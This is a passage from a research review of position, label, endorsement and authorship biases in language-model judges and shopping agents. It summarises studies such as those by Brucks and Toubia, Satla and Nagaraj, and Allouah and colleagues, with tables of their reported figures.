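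The smallest Qwen3 reversed its judgement on 32.0% of the pairs, and the MiniMax models did so on 11.7–14.7%. The more accurate judges reversed much less often (the correlation between accuracy and reversal rate was −0.957 across the eight judges). Every judge reversed some judgements, and M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, had the highest rate of the MiniMax models, at 14.7%.

This correlation is partly arithmetic, because a judge that reverses on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that reverses on 32% of pairs can therefore be right at most 84% of the time across both orders. The smallest Qwen3 was right only 46% of the time, so reversals alone don't account for its low accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation on only one of their four datasets, with judges from two model families, and they don't claim that greater ability causes fewer reversals.

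When the options are very similar, a stronger judge may be no more consistent. In the LLM Position Bias Benchmark (@LechMazur, 2026), judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model reversed on 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4, a much more recent OpenAI model than GPT-4o-mini, had the highest rate at 66%. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini reversed about as often as the older GPT-4o-mini, at 27% against 28% when the article came first and 49% against 46% when it came last.

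LLMBar pairs have a correct answer, which a better judge is more likely to find. Two light edits of one story may be equally good, in which case greater ability would help little. None of these studies appears to include a judge released in the second half of 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models still strongly favour one position.

### Position as a fallback

Many researchers explain position effects as a fallback that decides the verdict when a judge finds little difference in quality. The logit model for the apple answers shows how this could work. That judge has a combined lean of 1.1 towards the first slot and its label. With greedy decoding, it picks the same winner in both orders when its preference d exceeds 1.1 in either direction, and picks the first slot both times when d is smaller.

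In this example, the lean is the same for every pair, but it is large enough to change the winner only when the pair is close. A concentration of reversals on close pairs therefore doesn't prove that judges start to rely on position when they are unsure. To test that claim, a researcher would have to estimate the lean separately for close and distant pairs, which requires probabilities or many repeated runs.

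*Who Judges Matters* (2026) calculates how often a judge would name a different winner when the two answers swap positions. An undecided judge that favours neither position would reverse at most 50% of the time. If it picks the better answer with probability r, independently in each order, it reverses with probability 2r(1 − r). A judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q reverses at least 50% of the time, with probability q² + (1 − q)².

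The Gemma judge in that study reversed on 78.8% of pairs, too many for indecision alone to explain. If it followed only position, q would be about 0.88. A rate below 50% is ambiguous, but the direction of the reversals can show whether the judge favours a position. GPT-5-mini reversed on 49% of the Guardian pairs with the article last. Random choices could produce that rate, but they would have split the reversals about evenly between the two slots, and about five-sixths went to the second.

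To show that judges reverse more often on close pairs, a study needs to measure closeness independently of the reversals. Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap had a strong influence on consistency, but they calculated the gap from the judge's own verdicts. They measured how far an AI model's win rate against a fixed opponent was from 50%, counting each reversal as a tie. More reversals therefore bring the win rate closer to 50%. A judge that reverses on 40% of pairs can't produce a gap of more than 30 points, whatever the quality of the answers, so part of the relationship between the gap and consistency comes from how the gap was calculated.

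Brocai and Becker avoid this problem by using human ratings. Teachers had compared the school texts in pairs, and human graders had scored the essays from 1 to 6. The table shows the reversal rates for the quarter of pairs that people rated closest together and the quarter they rated farthest apart.

| Judge | School texts, close | School texts, far | Essays, close | Essays, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
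| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

On both tasks, every judge reversed its choice more often on close pairs, which is good evidence that position matters most when the options are close in quality. But Gemma-3-4B picked the first option in both orders on about half of the pairs that people rated farthest apart, so position strongly affected this judge even when the options were not close.

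Zarei and colleagues tested whether the similarity of the two texts explains the reversals and found almost no relationship. Their main measure is the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of each summary, with a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.876 for the 3,412 reversed pairs and 0.868 for the 6,188 consistent pairs, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In three of the eight settings, the reversed pairs were slightly less similar. A second measure, which compares who did what to whom in each summary, gave 0.375 for reversed pairs and 0.371 for consistent pairs.

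Zarei and colleagues still favour the fallback explanation. They argue that because all their summaries describe the same article at the same length, the judge has little to choose between in nearly every pair, so position can decide any of them. The similarity figures are compatible with this reading but give it little support, because they measure similarity in wording rather than quality. Two answers about cut apples might differ only in saying to soak the slices for ten minutes or ten hours, which would make one much worse than the other. The lemon juice and salted water answers share few words but could be equally useful.

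When the judges could declare a tie, the pairs they called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs with a winner in both orders. In standard deviations, that gap is over three times as large as the gap between reversed and consistent pairs. The similarity measure therefore reflects some of what makes a judge call two summaries equal, but reversals seem to depend on it much less. This is modest evidence against the idea that judges reverse on exactly the pairs they would otherwise call ties.

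The two layouts are another reason to think that closeness in quality only partly explains the reversals. When the article moved to the end, GPT-5-mini's reversal rate rose from 27% to 49% and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 53% to 33%, even though the pairs of summaries, and so any real differences in quality, stayed the same. Closeness can help explain which pairs reverse, but the size and direction of the preference for one position must come from the judge and the prompt.

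Shaik and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of their four judges, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The classifiers were better than a baseline without activations at predicting which new pairs would reverse. The activations may reflect how similarly the judge rates the two options, but they could equally reflect how strongly it favours one position on that pair.

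If reversals fall mostly on close pairs, they may do little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker point out that, in the Bradley–Terry model, changing the winner of a pair alters the evidence in proportion to the gap in strength, which is tiny for close pairs. Gemma-3-4B reversed on 78% of all the school text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, but their rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Those rankings used both orders, so each reversal counted as a tie. A user who runs only one order can't detect reversals and treat them as ties. This matters when the user needs the winner of a particular pair, because on most of these pairs Gemma-3-4B would have chosen whichever text came first.

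## Whether neutral labels such as letters and numbers matter

Part of a judge's apparent preference for a slot may be a preference for the slot's label. Some kinds of label may affect the choice more than others.

Arbitrary identifiers such as ZK and RV have no obvious order or meaning. Letters, list numbers and article numbers have an order, although it is not meant to indicate quality. Familiar words such as "blue" or "stable" have meanings that a model may carry over to the option, even when instructed not to.

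Label effects have two main explanations. A judge gives its verdict by writing a label, and some labels may be more probable than others before the judge has read either option, perhaps because they are more common in its training text. Such a judge would favour the same label wherever it appeared and whatever the question. Alternatively, an ordered label may suggest a rank, since "A" is the top school grade and "1" means first place. In that case, the judge would favour "A" when asked for the better option and "B" when asked for the worse one.

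### Letters in multiple-choice tests

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate labels from slots in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. (This is not the group that wrote the "impartial judge" template.) They tested 20 models on questions with four or five options. Moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-30B from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%.

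Moving an answer to A also moves it to the first position, so the researchers ran two further experiments to separate the effects of letter and position. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that B could come first or last. In the other, they removed the letters, so the model had to choose by the text of the options. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across four groups of questions, those whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. A model with no bias would score zero. The table shows this measure, in percentage points, for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and ARC, a test of school science.

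| Labels | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| A to D, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling the letters barely changed GPT-3.5's bias, while removing them almost eliminated it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues concluded that a preference for particular letters was a main cause. But without letters, GPT-3.5 also had to repeat the whole option, which may explain part of the improvement. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, kept a marked bias without letters, and Llama 2 70B's bias rose slightly on both tests.

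GPT-3.5 was less biased with numbers than with capital letters on both tests, although Zheng, Zhou and colleagues did not consider the reduction remarkable. *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result. When GPT-3.5 had to pick items from a list, it was usually less likely to return the first three if the items were numbers than if they were letters, but it also returned the wrong number of items more often.

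In other tasks, removing the letters did not help. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write four-option questions and found that the models put the correct answer first more often without letters. *Hearing the Order* (2025) tested models that take audio as input and found that letters usually improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce the position effect.

### Labels and order varied independently

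The most detailed evidence on choices between two options comes from the first study by Brucks and Toubia. They asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at a temperature of 0, to compare two sets of items, such as five countries each, with a reference set. They drew the sets at random, so neither option was generally the better answer.

There were 30 triplets of sets in each of six categories, or 180 in total. GPT-4 saw each triplet in 32 prompts, which combined five features:

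- letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) as labels
- the labels of the two options in the usual or the reversed order
- the two sets themselves in either order
- a question about which set was "closer" or which was "farther"
- a request to explain the answer or an instruction not to

The reference set was always labelled A or #, so the choice was between B and C or between % and *. GPT-4 failed to complete the task in 313 of the 5,760 runs, which left 5,447.

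Overall, GPT-4 chose the first option in 63.21% of cases. When the options were labelled B and C, it chose B in 74.27%. The paper also gives B's figure as 63.21% in one place, but this almost certainly repeats the first-option figure by mistake, since B's shares in the "closer" prompts (79.68%) and "farther" prompts (68.60%) average about 74%.

Using symbols as labels weakened the label effect, with GPT-4 choosing % over * in only 54.16% of cases, but strengthened the position effect. If the failed runs were spread evenly across the prompts, these two results are enough to calculate how often GPT-4 chose the first option under each label.

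| | Letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| First option chosen | 53.55% | 73.35% |
| B or % chosen | 74.27% | 54.16% |
| First option chosen when its label is B or % | 78% | 78% |
| First option chosen when its label is C or * | 29% | 69% |

With the labels in their usual order, GPT-4 chose the first option 78% of the time whether it saw letters or symbols, so an ordinary swap test would have shown the same bias for both. When the letters were reversed, so that the first option was labelled C, GPT-4 chose it only 29% of the time, which means that its bias mostly followed the label. With symbols, the bias mostly followed the option's position instead. Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relied more on order when the labels were weaker cues.

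The paper attributes the label effect to a preference for common tokens, since B is more common than C. The same experiment with two other models complicates this explanation.

| Model | First option chosen | B over C | % over * |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.21% | 74.27% | 54.16% |
| Llama 3.1 | 58.14% | 76.70% | 76.73% |
| GPT-3 | 53.16% | 64.10% | 77.15% |

Llama 3.1 preferred % to * as strongly as it preferred B to C, and GPT-3's preference for % was stronger than its preference for B. Frequency in the training text could still explain these preferences if % is more common there than *. Even so, the results show that unusual labels are not necessarily neutral.

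The question also affected the size of both effects. GPT-4 chose the first option 70.36% of the time when asked which set was closer and 56.37% when asked which was farther. The model may have confused the labels with the content. B is nearer to A in the alphabet than C is, and the first option is nearer to the reference set on the page. If GPT-4 relied only on that nearness, it would favour B for "closer" and C for "farther".

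The model favoured B for both questions. About 5.5 percentage points of this preference changed with the question and 24 did not, so nearness can explain only a small part of the label effect. For the first slot, the corresponding figures are 7 and 13 points. Brucks and Toubia also suggest that "closer" is the more familiar question, and that models, like people, may rely more on shortcuts when a question is familiar.

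Asking GPT-4 to justify its answer reduced how often it chose the first option, from 67.87% to 58.28%, and how often it chose the option labelled B, from 78.76% to 69.50%. But the same request made GPT-3 favour the first option more.

The effects were largest when combined. GPT-4 chose B in 91.67% of cases when the labels were in the order A, B, C and the question was "which is closer?", which is probably how most people would write the prompt. Llama 3.1 was most biased with the same question and the symbols in their usual order, choosing the label % in 99.44% of cases.

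These figures probably overstate how much labels matter when one option is clearly better. Two randomly drawn sets of countries often give little reason to prefer either, so the label can have more influence on the choice. All three models are also old.

### Choosing between meaningless identifiers

Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick one of four labels with no content attached. In other versions of the task, the model ranked the labels or explained its choice. They ran each combination of model version, task and label set 50 times and kept those with at least 40 usable answers. This left 1,053 combinations across 59 model versions. The table shows how many of these had choices too uneven to attribute to chance.

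| Kind of label | Example | Uneven combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary identifier | RV | 199 of 363 | 55% |
| Ordered label | A1 | 245 of 309 | 79% |
| Familiar word | risky | 299 of 381 | 78% |

The version of Cohere Command that favoured RV chose it in 47 of 48 usable answers, including all 37 in which RV was not listed first. Grok 3, whose choices followed the order of the options, chose RV in 11 of 50. Satla and Nagaraj's sample prompt numbers its options from 1 to 4. If the prompts that included RV did the same, Grok 3 may have been responding to the number 1 rather than to the first position.

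Models chose unevenly among ordered labels more often than among arbitrary ones, as one would expect if order suggests rank. Llama 3.1 405B chose A1 in all 50 answers, and Command R, a Cohere model, gave four explanations that described the lower number in A1 as a sign of priority. But one version of GPT-5.6 chose A3 most often, in 23 of 50 answers, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the top rank. A1 also differs from RV as a string of text, so its advantage may have nothing to do with order.

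The preferences for familiar words are hard to predict. When the prompt described the words as meaningless, Command R Plus chose "risky" in 47 of 49 answers, and GPT-5.5 chose "stable" in 44 of 50. A word's effect can also depend on its position. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used prompts with two colours, each paired with a number. When "white" came first, the model tended to choose the colour with the higher number, and when "white" came second, it tended to choose whichever colour came first.

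The prompt permitted every label and did not ask for a random one, so always answering RV is as correct as varying the answer. A judge that must name a winner between two equally good answers is in a similar position. A preference for one label becomes a problem when someone treats the verdict as evidence that one answer is better, or when one AI model's answers get the favoured label more often than another's.

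### When new labels change the answer

A preference among meaningless labels may disappear when the options have content. Satla and Nagaraj tested this with 60 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each of 41 model versions answered every question four times: in its original form, with new labels, in a new order and as an exact repeat. They relabelled a five-option question by keeping the options in place and changing the labels from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, D, E, A. They reordered it by moving the last option to the front with its label attached.

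The table shows how much more often answers changed with new labels or a new order than with an exact repeat. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Models | New labels | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 18 versions, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, at temperature 0 | 6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | 8.2 (5.7 to 10.7) |
| 10 versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, at temperature 0 | 11.8 (7.2 to 17.2) | 16.6 (11.8 to 21.4) |
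| 13 versions of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, with no temperature requested | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.2) |

Newer models were not always steadier, since GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 changed more answers than the mostly older models in the first group. Neither change had much effect on the third group, possibly because models such as o3 reason at length before they answer, which may reduce the label's influence. But the groups differ in both models and settings, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

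Relabelling mostly changed answers that were already wrong. On the 50 questions with an objective answer, it changed 95 of 498 answers from the GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 group, while an exact repeat changed 26. Of the 95 changed answers, 31 went from wrong to right, 38 from one wrong answer to another and 26 from right to wrong. Labels therefore seem to matter most on questions the model cannot answer reliably, much as position matters most when two options are close.

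Relabelling lettered options weakens all these experiments because it puts the letters out of alphabetical order, which may confuse a model regardless of any bias towards particular letters. Arbitrary identifiers avoid this problem because they have no usual order.

A strong preference among meaningless labels also did not predict how many answers relabelling would change. For the 17 versions with both measurements, the association was 0.04, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.33. With so few models, a moderate relationship remains possible, but users can't assume that a model with a strong label preference will change more of its verdicts when the labels change.

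### "Case 1" and "(A)" in moral dilemmas

Labels might have more influence in moral dilemmas because these have no agreed answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. The model reads two cases, each describing who would die and who would survive, and chooses the better one.

They first used Llama 2 7B to repeat an earlier study that had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. The preferences reversed because of how the earlier study had generated its scenarios. In about three-quarters of the scenarios that set old people against young ones, Case 1 spared the old. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem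 to value the old more, and one that always answered "(B)" would seem to value the young more.

Oh and Demberg then generated 50,000 balanced scenarios and tested four open-weight models. The table shows how often a model switched its preferred case after a change to the original prompt.

| Model | "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | Case numbers exchanged, order kept | Cases swapped, numbers stay with slots | New separator between sections |
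|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% | 11% |

Some of these changes happened by chance, because Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6. They did not report an exact repeat, but the last column, where only a separator changed, gives a rough upper limit on the effect of chance, which should be about equal in every column. The change to "(A)" and "(B)" exceeded this limit by 8 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

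Exchanging the case numbers affected only 10% of Mistral 7B's choices, while swapping the cases affected 78%. This result fits a preference for a position much better than a preference for a particular label, which is how Oh and Demberg interpret it, because a model that followed the label would have switched cases whenever the numbers were exchanged.

Llama 3.1 70B behaved differently, changing 37% of its choices when the numbers moved and 19% when the cases moved. This could happen if the model favoured the number of one case and the position of the other in the original prompt. Putting Case 2 before Case 1 may also have made the prompt confusing.

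The labels mattered less when there was no dilemma. Oh and Demberg report high accuracy across their prompts in scenarios where one case killed the people and the other spared them.

### Whether people react to labels too

People's answers can also change with the labels. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared five open-weight models with human annotators, who rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it. Ten people judged each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

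Replacing the set of labels had the clearest effect on people's answers. Their offensiveness ratings changed when the scale had different steps or stronger or weaker wording, and their choice of emotion changed when synonyms replaced the original names. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels had a smaller but detectable effect, while writing the labels in capitals had no detectable effect.

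Many of these changes may be legitimate, because the labels in this study were the possible answers, not names for competing texts, and a synonym for an emotion may describe a slightly different feeling. The study shows that people don't treat similar sets of answers as interchangeable, but not whether they would prefer an essay called "A" to the same essay called "B".

### Numbered articles and numbered badges

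No published study appears to directly test numbered articles or numbered badges in pairwise judging. The closest evidence comes from experiments with arbitrary codes and with assistants labelled with letters.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, used GPT-4o to judge pairs of texts with a prompt based on the "impartial judge" template. They tested both orders of the texts with both assignments of the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and the results changed when they swapped only the names. The paper shows the size of the change only in charts and does not report repeating these comparisons with identical prompts. The lack of repeats is a serious gap because nearly half of GPT-4o's scores differed when it scored single answers twice with the same prompt. The experiment suggests that a name can affect a pairwise verdict on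 quality, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay by Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that judges across eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 percentage points. If that reduction applied to the average, the favoured option would still receive 54% to 57% of the verdicts. The essay does not separate the effect of the label from that of position, so the remaining bias could come from either.

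The labels "Article 14" and "Article 52" would probably produce a weaker label effect than "A" and "B" in many judges, but there is no good reason to expect the effect to disappear. It is much harder to predict which number a judge would favour. When Satla and Nagaraj asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, 38 of 43 model versions returned 7 most often, on average in about 94% of their answers. Between 1 and 100, one version of Cohere Command Plus returned 87 all 50 times. Generating a number is a different task from choosing between two articles, but these results show that models do not treat numbers as interchangeable. A judge might therefore favour a text labelled "Article 7" over one labelled "Article 52" because of the number.

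If a judge reacts to numbers as GPT-4 did to symbols, it may also rely more on which article comes first.

A test with a single pair of numbers would not show which kind of number a judge favours. If a judge favoured Article 14 over Article 52 in both orders, whichever text each label was attached to, it might favour smaller numbers or it might just favour 14. Adding Article 7 and Article 71 would help separate these explanations. A judge that favours smaller numbers should choose 7 over 14 and 52 over 71, whereas one that favours only 14 should choose 14 over 7 and show no preference between 52 and 71.

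## Badges, author names and other labels that carry information

Some labels contain a claim about an option, for example that an editor chose it, a company paid to promote it or a person wrote it. These labels often sway judges, sometimes strongly. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the claim is as evidence.

### When a badge is evidence

Suppose a food scientist reads the two answers about cut apples and puts the badge "Food scientist's choice" on the one she thinks is better. If she is right two times in three, a judge with no other reason to prefer either answer should favour the badged one at odds of 2 to 1. In the logit model, the badge should add ln 2, or about 0.7. If an experimenter assigns the same badge by tossing a coin, the odds are 1 to 1 and the badge should add ln 1, which is zero.

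When badges are assigned at random, badged and unbadged options don't differ in any other way on average, so the experimenter can measure how much the badge influences the judge. That influence isn't necessarily irrational, because such badges often carry information outside the experiment and the judge can't know that these were assigned at random. The judge may have been deceived without reasoning badly, like a patient who trusts a forged medical diploma.

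This defence has limits. A scientist who is right two times in three justifies odds of 2 to 1, not 20 to 1. A judge that has already weighed the scientist's reasons should add less than 0.7 to the log-odds for her badge, or it will count the same evidence twice. If the judge can settle the question from the texts alone, such as which answer is shorter, the badge should add nothing. Satla and Nagaraj similarly distinguish a source's verified track record, which may be a legitimate reason for trust, from the authorship labels they assigned in their experiments.

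### Badges in online shops

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop where an AI agent chose one of eight products, shown in two rows of four, rather than comparing a pair. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page. Each version had randomly arranged products, random tags, and small random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The prompt asked the agent to choose a good product for a typical person.

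They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Each product has a score, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to e raised to that score. A tag's coefficient is the amount it adds to the score, and e raised to the coefficient is the odds ratio, the factor by which the tag multiplies the odds of choosing the product.

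For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" tag had a coefficient of 1.897, which means it multiplied the odds that the model would choose a product by about 6.7 (e^1.897). A product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time would be chosen about 43% of the time with the tag. The table gives the coefficients for all three models, with odds ratios in brackets.

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
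|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.060 (2.9) | 0.802 (2.2) | 1.897 (6.7) |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 (0.87) | −0.248 (0.78) | −0.263 (0.77) |
| Scarcity tag ("Only 3 Remaining") | −0.076 (0.93) | −0.105 (0.90) | −0.342 (0.71) |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.224 (3.4) | 1.045 (2.8) | 0.344 (1.4) |

The scarcity effects for Claude and GPT-4.1 are too small to distinguish from zero. For both models, moving a product to the top row helped it more than the endorsement did, while for Gemini the endorsement mattered far more.

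Allouah and colleagues suggest that the agents treat "Overall Pick" as a credible signal and give less weight to advertising, as human shoppers do. That is reasonable in a real shop, but the amount of weight they gave the tag seems hard to justify. The tag offset a price increase of 65% for GPT-4.1, 92% for Claude and 138% for Gemini. The page already showed each product's rating and number of reviews, so the tag would have to add a lot of information to be worth that much.

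In a later round, the researchers told the agents not to be influenced by position and to consider only the title, price, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags". A third prompt added that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows the coefficients from that round.

| Model and feature | Default prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 1.250 | 1.039 | 0.602 |
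| Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" | 1.009 | 0.686 | −0.010 |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 1.076 | 0.977 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1, "Overall Pick" | 0.786 | 0.582 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 0.659 | 0.420 | −0.206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Overall Pick" | 2.183 | 1.482 | 0.285 |

The agents still showed most of the position effect after being told to ignore position. Allouah and colleagues describe the changes for Claude and GPT-4.1 as statistically insignificant, although Claude's top-row coefficient fell by about three standard errors if the two estimates are independent. In both models, the instruction reduced the endorsement's effect by a larger proportion than the position effect, possibly because of the word "perhaps". The endorsement had almost no effect on either model once the agents were told that the user cared about price.

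*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on pairs of products. The agent opened two product pages in separate tabs and put the one it judged better in the cart. The researchers added one of ten statements under the title of the first product, the second or neither. They used 50 pairs that differed in price and rating, then 50 new pairs with equal ratings, and finally the same new pairs with equal prices too. The table shows how many percentage points the statements added to a product's chance of being chosen.

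| Chooser | Ratings and prices differ | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

For most models, the statements had the largest effect when price and rating did not favour one product over another. They did not affect GPT-4.1 Nano's choices because it nearly always chose the product shown first.

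These averages combine very different statements. The most effective was that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had named the product its top pick. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, but a free second item is a benefit, so an agent that prefers that offer may be choosing well. An agent that believes a product is Wirecutter's top pick also has a good reason to choose it when ratings and prices are equal, so a shift of 50 points in that condition is weak evidence of irrationality.

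Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more susceptible than people. This holds on average across ratings, prices, order and statements, but for the statements alone, nine of the 17 models shifted less than the 30 human participants did on the same pairs.

Six of the models also received a description of the user. The statements had almost no effect if the user didn't trust expert recommendations, but the models followed them almost every time if the user valued such recommendations highly. When the user isn't described, much of a badge's influence may therefore come from the model's guess about what the user would want.

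### Who wrote the text

Authorship is often weaker evidence than an endorsement, because the judge can read the whole text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested the influence of authorship with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Evaluators (556 people and 13 models) then chose which of two passages better matched a given style. The passages were shown with no authors' names, the correct names or swapped names.

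| GPT-4's version chosen | No names | Correct names | Swapped names | Correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | +13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 points |

Both groups favoured whichever passage had the human label, and the shift was 2.5 times as large for the models. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect in models when the labels were simply "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again when they were "a human" and "an award-winning AI", so Queneau's fame does not explain the shift. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14 against Queneau's, and the shift was 25.8 points.

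One of the styles, the lipogram, can be judged without knowing the author. It avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", and anyone can check that the translation of Queneau's version contains no "e" while GPT-4's contains nine. A model could have learnt that AI writing is usually worse, which would make the label weak evidence of quality, but that doesn't justify relying on the label here. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with the correct names and 23 of 36 with the names swapped. People chose it less often when the names were swapped, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 with the correct names.

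The models' reasons changed along with their choices. In the second study, the same model chose a different passage after the label swap in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, but the reversed arguments nearly always favoured the passage with the human label. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented vocabulary in Queneau's science-fiction version when it carried his name and called the vocabulary excessive when the passage carried GPT-4's.

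Judges may also leave the label out of their explanations. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of stories, then swapped the labels between the two texts. The judges most favoured texts labelled as written by an expert, followed by those labelled as human, language model and unknown. When explaining their choices, they mentioned the human, model and unknown labels at most about 2% of the time.

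In an earlier study by the same group, *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown", and 44% of the time with the labels reversed. Swapping "human" and "LLM" made a difference of 4 percentage points for factual answers and 16 for stories, where quality is harder to check.

Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. The newer label shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points for factual answers and 16 for stories, and Llama 3 70B's by 37 and 14. A larger shift for factual answers makes some sense, because an old explanation is more likely to be out of date, whereas age doesn't make a story worse. But Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points, which is hard to justify that way.

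Models are not always more susceptible to source labels than people are. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), human raters rated comments as more logically accurate when the label named a human author than when it named an AI or gave no source. The models' ratings didn't differ significantly between labels. The raters scored each comment separately, and a logical fallacy is easier to identify than a flaw in style.

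### Model names and "your own answer"

Some labels name the AI model that wrote a text. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts on ten topics. Each model then chose the best of the three posts on each topic. The posts carried no names, the correct names or false names. The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they carried its name but 18% when they carried Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when the posts carried no names and 11% when they carried the correct names.

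These results mix two possible influences, because "Claude" is a name with a reputation and also one judge's own name. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by using no model names. They told each judge that a set of 20 story ingredients, picked from a list of 200, was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". A set of ingredients gave the judges no writing style to recognise.

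Ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated one set at a time on a seven-point scale. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own pick than when it was labelled as another model's. Who had actually picked the set had no detectable effect on its score. Compared with their ratings of sets without a label, six judges gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own and lower ratings to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

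The effect also depended on the criterion. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals scored on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Satla and Nagaraj found a smaller difference. Averaged over 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when the prompt attributed it to the judge rather than to another model. The label didn't make the models more reluctant to correct mistakes. In the matched comparison, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. That test may have been too easy to reveal a difference, but on a harder set of public questions the difference in final accuracy was also close to zero.

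A judge may also rate text lower when the text is labelled as its own. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings of how much four models agreed with short statements on social and political topics. Three of the models agreed less with a statement when told that they had written it.

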